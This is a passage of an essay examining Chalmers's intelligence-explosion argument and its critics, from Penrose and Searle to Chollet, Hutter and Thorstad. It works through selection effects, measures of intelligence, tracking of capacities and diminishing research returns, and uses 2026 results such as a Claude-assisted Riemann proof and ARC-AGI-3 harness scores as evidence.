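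Even with this reply, the claim that machines will reach human level "before long" is harder to defend if Penrose is right, because engineers would first have to find and master a process that nobody has identified. The resulting devices might also be harder to copy and speed up than software, and Chalmers relies on fast hardware for the later steps. The reply is weaker still against Lucas, who ranked people above machines of every kind.

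The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that the brain does not work by applying rules to symbols, as most AI programs of the time did. But he allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system of another kind, such as a network of simple connected units. Today's leading AI systems are networks of roughly that kind. Dreyfus was arguably right about the programs he criticised, but his argument gives little reason to expect that their successors will fall short of human level.

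The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block accepted for the sake of argument that people could emulate a brain, but denied that the emulation would have a mind. In Searle's best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Block imagined a machine that finds each reply in an immense table of stored conversations. The man and the machine both seem to converse intelligently without understanding what they are saying.

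Chalmers sets this objection aside by defining intelligence, for the purposes of the argument, in terms of behaviour and dispositions to behave. That is fair, because a design for a better machine works equally well whether or not its designer understood it. But the definition leaves open whether a world full of such machines would contain anyone conscious, which matters a great deal to whether an intelligence explosion would be good.

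It doesn't help against someone who thinks that a nonphysical mind changes what the brain does in ways that no artificial system could reproduce. On this view, a machine couldn't behave as a human does. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this strong form of it, though he doesn't consider the question entirely settled.

Three other sceptics in the symposium thought that AI would lack something essential to human intelligence. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield named understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen named embodiment, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn named culture. Chalmers replied that designers can put AI in a robot body among other intelligent systems, or simulate the surroundings along with the brain. Aleksander thought that designers would need complete knowledge of their own minds. Chalmers answered that brute-force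 emulation requires very little theory, because people could copy the brain first and understand it later by experimenting on the copy.

### Whether evolution was lucky

The evolutionary argument has a subtler problem, which Shulman and Bostrom (2012) analysed for the symposium in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces it. The people on that planet would find that evolution had produced them, exactly as they would if intelligence evolved almost everywhere. Nobody would exist on the other planets to notice the failure. This observation selection effect threatens step 2, because engineers couldn't expect to repeat a success that needed so much luck.

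How serious the threat is depends on what people can infer from their own existence, which is unsettled. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, each observer should reason as if randomly selected from all observers in some class, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Under the *self-indication assumption*, one's own existence also favours hypotheses on which many observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know this, and you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. With self-sampling alone, you would be certain to be in such a room after heads, but would have only a 1 per cent chance of it after tails. The odds are therefore 100 to 1 for heads, a probability of 100/101. With self-indication added, you should start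 by considering tails a hundred times as likely as heads, because it creates a hundred times as many people. Learning that your room is one of the first ten then brings the odds back to even.

The two assumptions give very different answers about how easily intelligence evolves. With self-sampling alone, every evolved intelligent being finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, whether this was easy or hard, so the fact is not evidence for either hypothesis. Self-indication makes the easy hypothesis 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the hard one. Even if all other evidence favoured the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts self-indication should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent on the easy one. This rescues the evolutionary argument, but so easily that it is suspicious. By the same reasoning, anyone who gives any chance to a world with infinitely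 many observers like themselves has to become certain of it.

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, provides better evidence, because the selection effect guarantees only that each step needed for human intelligence happened once, among our ancestors. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still developed large central nervous systems, memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and elephants, whose line separated about 100 million years ago, are also very clever. So evolving a fairly capable brain from a primitive nervous system probably didn't require extraordinary luck.

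Luck may still have mattered before and after that stretch. In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once nervous systems exist. There may be a hard step between animals such as crows or chimpanzees and people. Or the wormlike ancestor may have had an unusually extensible brain design that only a very lucky planet would get. The absence of a second human-level species is weak evidence about which is right, since the first species to reach that level tends to take over the niche and drive its rivals extinct.

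The timing of evolution puts a limit on the luck. Call a step hard if it would on average take longer than the whole period in which Earth can support life. The chance of completing *n* such steps in time *t* is roughly proportional to *tⁿ*, so on lucky planets the last step usually comes late. Evolution needed about 4.5 billion years to produce people, and Earth had perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left. The share of successful planets that finish as early as ours is then about

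$$\left(\frac{4.54}{5.64}\right)^n,$$

which is a little over a fifth for seven steps and less than one in a billion for a hundred. Evolution therefore can't have needed hundreds of hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom add that, on the same model, at most one is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But a handful of hard steps could still make intelligence extremely rare.

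Shulman and Bostrom also estimated the computing power needed to rerun evolution on a computer. Simulating 10²⁵ neurons through a billion years of evolution, in one year of running time, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. (Their inputs seem to put the lower end nearer 10³⁴.) The fastest supercomputer of the day performed 10¹⁶, and a century of progress at the usual rate would add only about fifteen orders of magnitude. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation by selecting directly for intelligence, since evolution also selected for traits such as immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether the reduction would be five orders of magnitude or twenty-five.

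Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to self-indication, and he agreed that the octopuses count as evidence. But he concluded that the doubts about complexity and selection effects were serious enough to make emulation the primary argument and evolution the secondary one. This makes sense, because the emulation argument doesn't depend on how likely the brain was to evolve. Even if the brain is a one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ accident, it exists, and people can study and copy it.

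### From human level to beyond it

For the extension premise, Chalmers argues as follows.

1. If there is AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
2. If an extendible method produces AI, people will soon have the capacity to extend the method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI+ will follow soon after AI.

An extendible method is one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Steps 2 and 3 follow from this definition, so the argument depends on step 1. That step isn't trivial, because the standard method of producing human-level intelligence, having children, doesn't seem to be extendible. Chalmers remarks that better sex does not produce genius babies.

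Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either. Past a certain point, making an emulation of an average brain more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Chalmers's main argument for the first premise relies on emulation, so it doesn't directly support the second. To address this, he suggests that emulated brains, running fast or in large clusters, would help people find another method, and that researchers could modify the emulations or learn from them how cognition works. Machine learning doesn't have this problem, since people can improve the learning algorithm or let the system learn for longer. The leading systems of 2026 are products of machine learning, so the problem matters much less now than it did in 2010.

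An opponent can still hold that people are at or near the upper limit of intelligence, or that they cannot create anything more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached an upper limit. Shulman and Bostrom observe that greater intelligence often requires an animal to use more energy or mature more slowly. If so, human intelligence probably stopped increasing at about the point where such drawbacks outweighed the benefits for our ancestors, and machines face different trade-offs.

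Bringsjord tried to prove that ordinary AI can never lead to AI++. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot solve some well-defined problems, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop. Bringsjord argued that a system at the Turing level can never create one above it. He also argued that people are already above that level while AI has to remain at it, which would mean that AI can never match them.

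Chalmers made two replies to each argument. Against the first argument, he pointed out that intelligence in the ordinary sense varies enormously within the Turing level. If people are at that level, it includes mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that Einstein was near the top. Chalmers also replied that the theorem covers only what a system can create from its own resources and digital inputs. An AI that could manipulate noncomputational processes in nature, if there are any, might use them to build a super-Turing machine.

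In reply to the second argument, Chalmers saw little reason to believe that people are above the Turing level, since he rejects the Gödelian case for it. If people are natural systems above that level, engineers could also use the natural processes that put them there. The point about mice and Einstein is enough to defeat the first argument, because AI++ requires a gap in ordinary intelligence and Bringsjord's theorem is not about that kind of gap.

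### The position in late 2026

In 2010 the sceptics' best evidence was the field's record. Chalmers conceded that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult and that so many failed predictions should reduce people's confidence. The record looks very different now, most strikingly in mathematics.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of its model Claude had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. It failed, but it raised the proven share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6 per cent to at least 67.2 per cent. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it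 as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after using two independent tools to confirm that it proves the right statement and several separate programs to check the proof itself.

Claude had human help. According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics and replaced a technique in it that fails for whole numbers. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and wrote that near the end it "far outpaced me". He is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Fields medallist James Maynard said no human yet fully understands the proof.

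This doesn't refute Lucas or Penrose, whose argument concerns truths that a given machine can never prove. But mathematics was the field where they expected human insight to stay ahead, and here a machine supplied steps that people had missed for more than 160 years. The result is also evidence against the idea that systems trained largely on human work can't exceed the people they learned from. It is weaker evidence about research as a whole, because a person chose the approach.

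ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to ordinary cleverness. It puts an AI system into unfamiliar games without instructions, and the system has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. Human testers can solve all of the games. Software called a harness connects a model to the test. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model scores 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Astra scores 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains, compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

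The choice of harness matters more than the model's reasoning effort. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scores 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, but 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness at maximum effort. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested on the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8 and 62.7 per cent, which is still a large gain. OpenAI had already complained about the official setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), where Sol solves all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

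The Standard harness is the better guide for ranking models because it treats them all alike. The higher score seems more relevant to the equivalence premise, because that premise is about what a whole system can do, including its memory, and people don't have to write themselves notes to remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

Astra still falls well short of full marks on work much more routine than number theory. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of carrying out tasks on a computer. New models are also not always better at everything. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, found Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using a Claude model.

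People disagree about whether these results amount to human-level intelligence. In September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that it had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition or a test. After the Riemann proof, Elon Musk announced that superintelligence was here. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to an eight-year-old. Others answered that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that driverless taxis already carry passengers. NDTV reported the exchange in *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*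 (2026).

Chalmers's definitions don't settle what counts as human level. They require AI to match only an average person, which sounds easy for a system that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis, but they give no rule for weighing number theory against loading a dishwasher. An intelligence explosion requires skill at designing AI, which has little to do with driving. LeCun's examples still have some relevance, because chip factories and laboratories depend on physical work.

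Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has an obvious stake in the subject, but he gives a more useful list of what is missing. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes him as saying that the remaining gaps are in specialised know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation, and no longer in intelligence. The need for experiments could also hold back a speed explosion.

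## The view that intelligence is not one quantity that can grow

Wang's list treats intelligence as a single thing that a machine can have a lot of while lacking know-how and experiments. Several critics of the intelligence explosion reject this view. They doubt that "more intelligent" has a definite meaning when two systems are very different. If it doesn't, a series of machines, each more intelligent than the last, isn't a clear possibility. Chalmers accepts that AI+ and AI++ make no sense unless intelligence can be compared between systems.

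### One scale for every mind

Prinz complained in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* that Chalmers's argument proves both too much and too little. He and Nunn have also raised doubts about the concept of general intelligence. Differences between animals' abilities are one possible reason to doubt it. Some birds remember thousands of places where they have hidden seeds, which hardly anyone could do, and zoologists have many measures for different kinds of animal thinking but no common unit.

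A system that beats another at every task is more intelligent on any reasonable view. When each beats the other at something, the answer depends on how much weight each task gets, and no set of weights is obviously right. Good's definition avoids this problem for the first ultraintelligent machine, because such a machine surpasses everybody at everything. But a successor, which has to be a better designer than its maker, could be worse at law or medicine, and the definition would then leave open which of the two is more intelligent.

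Defenders of a single scale usually appeal to human psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists explain this by a general factor called *g*. Chalmers notes that many researchers accept *g*, but that the statistician Cosma Shalizi considers it a statistical artefact. To see how such an artefact could arise, suppose a mind consists of 500 small, unrelated abilities, like Block's bag of tricks, and every test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests then share about 125 abilities, and their scores correlate at about 0.5. Across ten such tests, the leading factor accounts for about 55 per cent of the variation in scores. This would look much like *g*, although the model contains no general ability.

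Even if *g* is real, it might apply only to people. Human brains share one basic plan, so whatever makes one brain work better may improve many abilities at once. Chalmers grants that correlations found in people need not hold in artificial systems.

Dennett expected any measure of intelligence that people devise to be so anthropocentric that it would distort what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion on that measure would still matter enormously. He added that the argument might also work for a less anthropocentric measure. The first answer seems right, but the argument also requires the measure to rise in step with skill at designing the next machine. A machine could raise its score on an IQ test by practising puzzles without getting any better at design.

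### Minds and their surroundings

As part of his worry about embodiment, Heylighen suggested that a lack of values could make an explosion level off, much as a shortage of resources could. Chalmers replied that Heylighen's only reason for this was that values need a rich environment, and that designers can provide one.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, developed the point about environments into a broader objection. In AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he says the idea of an intelligence explosion relies on an implicit definition of intelligence. In his 2017 essay on the implausibility of an explosion, he argues that the mistake is to treat intelligence as a property of a brain by itself. On Chollet's view, what a mind can do depends on its brain, body, upbringing and surroundings together. A human brain in an octopus's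 body at the bottom of the sea might not survive for long. Very high IQ scores don't reliably lead to great achievements either. Most of what makes people capable is outside their heads, in language, books, tools and institutions that took a civilisation thousands of years to build. An isolated machine with a better brain would therefore not necessarily achieve more.

This reading fits the facts about Turing at least as well as Chalmers's. Turing worked among mathematicians who had just made computation into a precise question, and equally gifted people elsewhere lacked that advantage.

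The obvious reply is that nobody plans to isolate the machine. An AI system can read the books, use the tools and work with people or with thousands of copies of itself. That deals with the octopus, but it doesn't fully answer Chollet, because an explosion needs surroundings that keep improving too. Suppose that skill at design depends equally on the brain and its surroundings, so that it is proportional to

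$$\sqrt{\text{brain} \times \text{surroundings}}.$$

If only the brain improves, a 10 per cent better brain is about 5 per cent better at designing the next one. This is the earlier model with $p = \tfrac12$, in which the total gain never passes 21 per cent. If the surroundings improve at the same rate as the brain, $p$ is 1 and the growth continues. So a defender of the explosion argument has to explain what would improve the laboratories, data and institutions as fast as the machines, but Chollet's argument doesn't show that an explosion is impossible.

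### Hutter's measure

Hutter agrees with most of Chalmers's paper but observes that Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" any proper definition of intelligence. Without one, he thinks, it is hard to say what it would mean for intelligence to explode. He prefers a definition from his earlier work with Shane Legg, on which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols, the intelligence of an agent π is

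$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here μ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Simpler environments therefore get more weight, and an environment that needs ten more bits than another gets about a thousandth as much.

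The measure applies to any agent and contains no human test questions, so it partly answers Dennett. But it still depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, which affects the length of the shortest program and can change how two agents rank. There is also no general method for computing $K$, so the formula is more useful for thinking about intelligence than for testing agents.

The weights add up to at most 1 and no reward exceeds 1, so no agent can score above 1. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest score. It considers every computable environment compatible with its experience, favours the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI would need infinite computing power, so real agents can only approach its score. Hutter says such a maximum would, at face value, make an intelligence explosion impossible.

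He uses two games to show what a bound would mean. In a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe, an agent that never loses is as intelligent as anything can be. A child can learn to play that well, and faster computers would not allow anyone to play better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end, but no feasible computer can carry it out. Chess programs could therefore keep improving for a very long time and never reach the limit.

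Whether this improvement counts as an explosion depends partly on the scale. If perfect chess scores 1 and successive programs score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, their gains shrink quickly. But on a scale that converts each score $I$ to $1/(1-I)$, the same programs score 10, 100 and 1,000, and scores have no upper limit. This is a worse problem than the one with logarithmic scales for anyone hoping to identify an explosion from a graph, because here the choice of scale determines whether there is a limit at all. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since a program that gains 0.001 is only slightly better.

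Chalmers requires superintelligence to be a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. This looks odd on Hutter's measure, where it is possible only if people score below 0.01. Hutter doubts that people are already close to optimal at achieving their goals, but he can't rule it out. He also allows that a tiny advantage in score might be decisive near the maximum, as split seconds are in a race, though he calls this a weak analogy. The bound alone doesn't show what a higher score would let an agent do, which is what matters for an explosion.

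### Whether speed counts

The formula is also relevant to the distinction between a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion. In Hutter's setup, the environment waits for the agent's next action, however long the agent takes. Two programs that always give the same answers therefore get the same score, even if one needs a second and the other a century. Hutter leaves open whether the faster program is more intelligent, but his measure seems to imply that it isn't.

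Most real environments keep changing while a mind thinks. If a mind speeds up while its surroundings don't, it can think longer before each action, which should improve its decisions. But it also gets less new information per hour of thought, which may limit how much the extra thinking helps. If the surroundings speed up instead, as when slow colleagues start to answer promptly, the mind has more information and less time to reason about it. If both speed up equally, only the pace of their interaction changes.

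So more speed can increase intelligence, but only if the program uses the extra time well and its play or reasoning is some way short of the best possible. A chess program in a timed game meets both conditions, since with more speed it searches more positions and finds better moves. A perfect tic-tac-toe player fails the second. Hutter adds that many learning programs stop improving on realistic problems while still well short of the optimum, however much computing they get. Chalmers's rule of counting speed separately from intelligence is convenient for the argument, but someone judging a machine by its decisions couldn't always apply it in practice.

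### An explosion without intelligence

Chalmers responds differently to people who doubt that intelligence is one thing. He replaces intelligence in the argument with two specific capacities. The first, G, is self-amplifying, which means roughly that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with more of it. The second, H, is a capacity that people care about and that rises when G rises enough. If people can build systems with more G than they have themselves, then G explodes, and H with it, unless something prevents this.

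For the formal version he defines a parameter as a function that gives every cognitive system a positive number. It measures a capacity if higher numbers always go with more of the capacity. He then needs the following definitions:

- G *strictly tracks* H in a class of systems if, whenever G(a) > G(b), the ratio H(a)/H(b) is at least G(a)/G(b). A doubling of G then at least doubles H.
- G *loosely tracks* H if, for every value y, there is some x such that any system in the class with G above x has H above y. There must also be such systems, so that the condition isn't empty.
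- G′(a) is the highest value of G that system a can give to a system it creates.
- A system is *downstream* from a if a chain of creators, each with less G than the system it creates, leads from a to it.
- G is *self-amplifying* relative to a if G′(a) > G(a) and G strictly tracks G′ in all systems downstream from a.

The argument has two premises, that G is self-amplifying relative to us and that G loosely tracks H downstream from us. Let AI₀ be us. Since G′(AI₀) > G(AI₀), we can create a system AI₁ with more G than we have. Let δ be the ratio G(AI₁)/G(AI₀), which is greater than 1. Strict tracking, together with the fact that we were able to create AI₁, gives

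$$G'(\mathrm{AI}_1) \;\ge\; \delta\, G'(\mathrm{AI}_0) \;\ge\; \delta\, G(\mathrm{AI}_1).$$

So AI₁ can create an AI₂ with at least δ times its own G. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and to each later system, so after n generations G is at least δⁿ times our own, and it eventually passes any limit. Loose tracking means that for any level of H, however high, some level of G guarantees it, and some generation reaches that level of G.

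The derivation is valid and does not refer to intelligence. It still assumes the proportionality thesis, as the requirement that G strictly track G′, but the thesis now concerns one capacity that people can name and perhaps test.

Chalmers also describes loose tracking informally, as requiring that a large enough increase in G can always produce some small increase in H. This is weaker than his formal definition and wouldn't support the conclusion. If H equals 2 − 1/G, every increase in G produces some increase in H, but H never reaches 2. The argument needs the formal definition, under which H has no upper limit.

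### From programming to science and wisdom

Let G be skill at AI programming, which is close to Chalmers's own example, and let H be scientific ability. Better AI programmers can write better simulations and build systems that read the literature and analyse data, so there is surely some link between G and H. How fast H grows depends heavily on the strength of that link. The table shows when H has grown a hundredfold if both capacities start at 1 and G grows by 10 per cent each generation.

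| Relation of H to G | Does G track H? | Growth in G needed | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = G | strictly | 100 times | 49 |
| H = √G | loosely | 10,000 times | 97 |
| H = 1 + log₁₀ G | loosely | 10⁹⁹ times | 2,392 |
| H = 2 − 1/G | no | no amount is enough | never |

The third row satisfies both of Chalmers's premises, so H still explodes, as he concludes, but at one generation a month this would take about 199 years. Science might be anywhere in the table, and different sciences might be in different rows. Pure mathematics is probably near the top, while a field that depends on watching patients for ten years would be lower down.

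Chalmers expects intelligence to correlate less well with wisdom than with a capacity such as calculation. A system that writes better and better training code would not obviously become a better judge of what is worth doing. If it doesn't, G can explode without any increase in wisdom.

Chalmers gets around this by arguing that G only needs to track H′, the capacity to create systems with H, rather than H itself. In his example, good designers may be no happier than bad ones but might be better at creating happy systems. Similarly, an unwise programmer might build a wise machine, which could even belong to a side branch that never designs anything.

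As Chalmers notes, the programmer has to want a wise machine for this to work. It also has to recognise one. A programmer can find out whether a program runs by running it, but judging whether advice is wise may take wisdom, or decades of seeing how the advice turned out. Programming skill helps much less with judging advice. H′ is therefore a more promising route to abilities that a poor performer can check, such as solving equations, than to wisdom.

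As with the proportionality thesis, Chalmers needs these links to hold only for a suitable class of systems and a limited number of generations. G and H can also increase each other even if neither amplifies itself alone. He calls the extent of the correlation a "substantive open question" but suspects there will be enough to make any explosion interesting.

So the critics can no longer say that the argument is meaningless without a single scale of intelligence, but they can say that the ability to program AI might explode while few other capacities grow with it. Chalmers's list of capacities that people care about includes making weapons and taking over the world as well as bringing about peace. If some of these grow with programming ability and others don't, the result could be worse than an explosion in all of them.

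### How far abilities rise together in today's systems

A new AI model usually does better than an older one on many tests at once, so correlations between test scores across models of different ages should show a large general factor. That isn't strong evidence for a single underlying ability. The 500 unrelated abilities would also produce such a factor, and so would making each new model larger and training it on more of everything. Similarly, children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both increase with age.

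An explosion driven by AI programming would select for programming skill in particular. In the model with 500 abilities, a random improvement to one of the abilities behind programming has an even chance of also helping with science. But designers who care only about programming would choose the improvements that raise it with the least effort, and those might rarely help with science. A correlation between skills across existing AI models, which companies build to be good at many things, could therefore weaken during an explosion, when the argument depends on it.

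The uneven results of 2026 give some reason for this worry. With the more generous harness, Astra did far better on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 than on the computer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, although the latter look more routine to a person. Scores on different tests have no common unit, which is part of the critics' argument. The blogger thezvi's complaint that Astra's successor was more intelligent but in many ways less useful is more relevant because it compares two generations of one family, though it is only one user's impression. A gain in one ability can evidently come with losses in others, but none of these results isolates skill at AI research, so they give no estimate of how much H a given increase in G would bring.

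*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that people should expect such a pattern. It rejects the linear model, which places all intelligent beings at least roughly on a line from less to more intelligent. On a nonlinear model, even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at tasks that seem obvious, and such failures don't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. Likewise, excellent performance on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, is poor evidence of broad ability. This argument counts against both LeCun's use of driving to dismiss claims of superintelligence and the inference from the Riemann proof that Claude must be good at running a laboratory.

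The ARC-AGI-3 scores also support part of Chollet's case. Astra did much better when a different harness handled its memory, so the result depended heavily on the model's surroundings. But engineers made that improvement in software, which AI systems increasingly write themselves. Some of the surroundings Chollet had in mind, such as institutions and a body, will be much harder to change.

A program can check a mathematical proof written in Lean, whereas most other fields have no such automatic check. Developers can therefore reward a system for every correct step without understanding the proof themselves. They can reward code that passes tests in the same way. These abilities may well improve along with skill at AI programming, because better programmers can build better training around a reliable check. Judgement about which experiments to run or which goals to pursue is probably less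 closely linked to programming skill, because the checks are slow or disputed.

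## The view that growth would slow down

Even if machines became better than people at programming AI, and each built a still better programmer, the gains could shrink every time. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives five reasons to expect something like this. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, and disputes only the assumption about growth. He says early on that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", but his arguments mostly support his weaker final conclusion, that nobody has given good enough reasons for much confidence in an explosion.

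### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount every year, and exponentially if it gains the same percentage. In hyperbolic growth, the kind that took Solomonoff's model to infinity, the percentage rises in proportion to the quantity. If $I$ is the quantity and $a$ is a constant, the rate of change $dI/dt$ is $a$ for linear growth, $aI$ for exponential growth and $aI^2$ for hyperbolic growth. The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and initially grow at 10 per cent a year.

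| Time | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 years | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 years | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 years | 2 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 50 years | 6 | 148 | – |

After five years the three are not far apart, so a short and noisy record can't show which kind of growth is under way.

Exponential growth is often slower than people imagine. Thorstad points out that a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and 20 years even with a doubling every two years. Most models of an explosion therefore use hyperbolic growth, which he regards as a very strong assumption. Chalmers doesn't need hyperbolic growth, because he claims only that superintelligence will arrive within decades of AI+, and a thousandfold increase in 20 years would be enough.

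An intelligence explosion also requires fast growth to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and under a 1960 model it would have reached infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad concludes that the claim of long exponential or hyperbolic growth in intelligence is extraordinary, meaning improbable before anyone looks at the specific evidence for it. Such a claim needs very strong evidence. In the comments on the *Summary* of his paper, a reader replied that the world economy has grown roughly hyperbolically over the long run, according to an analysis by David Roodman (2020). The reader thought that if this pattern continues, a very large rise in machine intelligence would be an unsurprising part of it. How extraordinary the claim looks therefore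 depends on the comparison chosen. Population is an awkward comparison for both sides, because it fitted a hyperbola for a long time and then stopped fitting it.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad's second reason is that discoveries get harder to make once the easy ones are gone, as in a deep pond where the fish near the surface are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while the growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent, so a dollar bought roughly half as much growth as before.

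Computer chips are a closer comparison for AI. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found in 2020 that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up the pace only by putting far more labour and money into research.

Thorstad allows that machines would cope better than humans with one cause of the decline in research productivity, the growing body of knowledge that every new researcher has to master. But easy discoveries run out because of the nature of the problem, so machines would face this too. Even a slow decline in productivity would become a large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

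Even if each step is harder than the last, progress might not slow down, because research effort might grow faster than the difficulty. A reader of the *Summary* made this objection, and standard economic models of growth through innovation can show the same pattern. If machines can do the research and its results pay for more machines, growth can accelerate despite the rising difficulty.

Bloom's figures are a good test case. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 gives 21.5 doublings. If the effort needed for one doubling rose eighteenfold over that time, each took about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. More transistors did not create more engineers, so the industry had to find the extra effort elsewhere. If the researchers were instead programs running on the chips, each doubling of computing power would add to the research effort. The table varies the size of that addition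 and assumes that the next doubling takes two years.

| Research effort added by each doubling | Length of each interval relative to the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.57 | all further doublings fit into 4.7 years |
| 41% | 0.81 | all further doublings fit into 10.5 years |
| 14% | 1 | one doubling every two years |
| 5% | 1.09 | doublings get further and further apart |

The top row is the four-year speed explosion with Bloom's diminishing returns added. They postpone the end of the series by eight months.

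The 4.7-year figure is only illustrative, because the calculation leaves out physical limits and assumes that programs could replace everything the industry spent its research money on, including expensive equipment. But it shows that even an eighteenfold fall in productivity is compatible with an explosion. The important comparison is between how fast research gets harder and how much its results add to the research effort. Drug approvals are a poor guide to this, because new drugs do not produce more drug researchers. For AI research, both quantities have to be measured separately.

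Thorstad never claims that diminishing returns are enough by themselves. He notes that several models of an explosion, including Roodman's, already include them. He demands evidence that effort would grow strongly enough to overcome them, and the 41 per cent and 5 per cent rows show why that demand is fair.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

A process can't run faster than its slowest part allows. If nine tenths of the work speeds up and one tenth doesn't, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. More generally, if a fraction $f$ of the running time speeds up by a factor $s$, the whole speeds up by

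$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

With $f = 0.9$, a tenfold improvement in the faster part makes the whole 5.3 times as fast, and a thousandfold improvement makes it 9.9 times as fast. Thorstad takes this point from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. He expects that some algorithms are already close to the best possible, and he doubts that mines, factories and power stations could all become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

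He first says that one bottleneck is enough to slow growth, but in summing up he says that one would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. The arithmetic supports only the first claim. Research at ten times the present speed would fit a century of progress into a decade. That isn't a singularity in the strict sense, but it could be enough for Chalmers's purposes.

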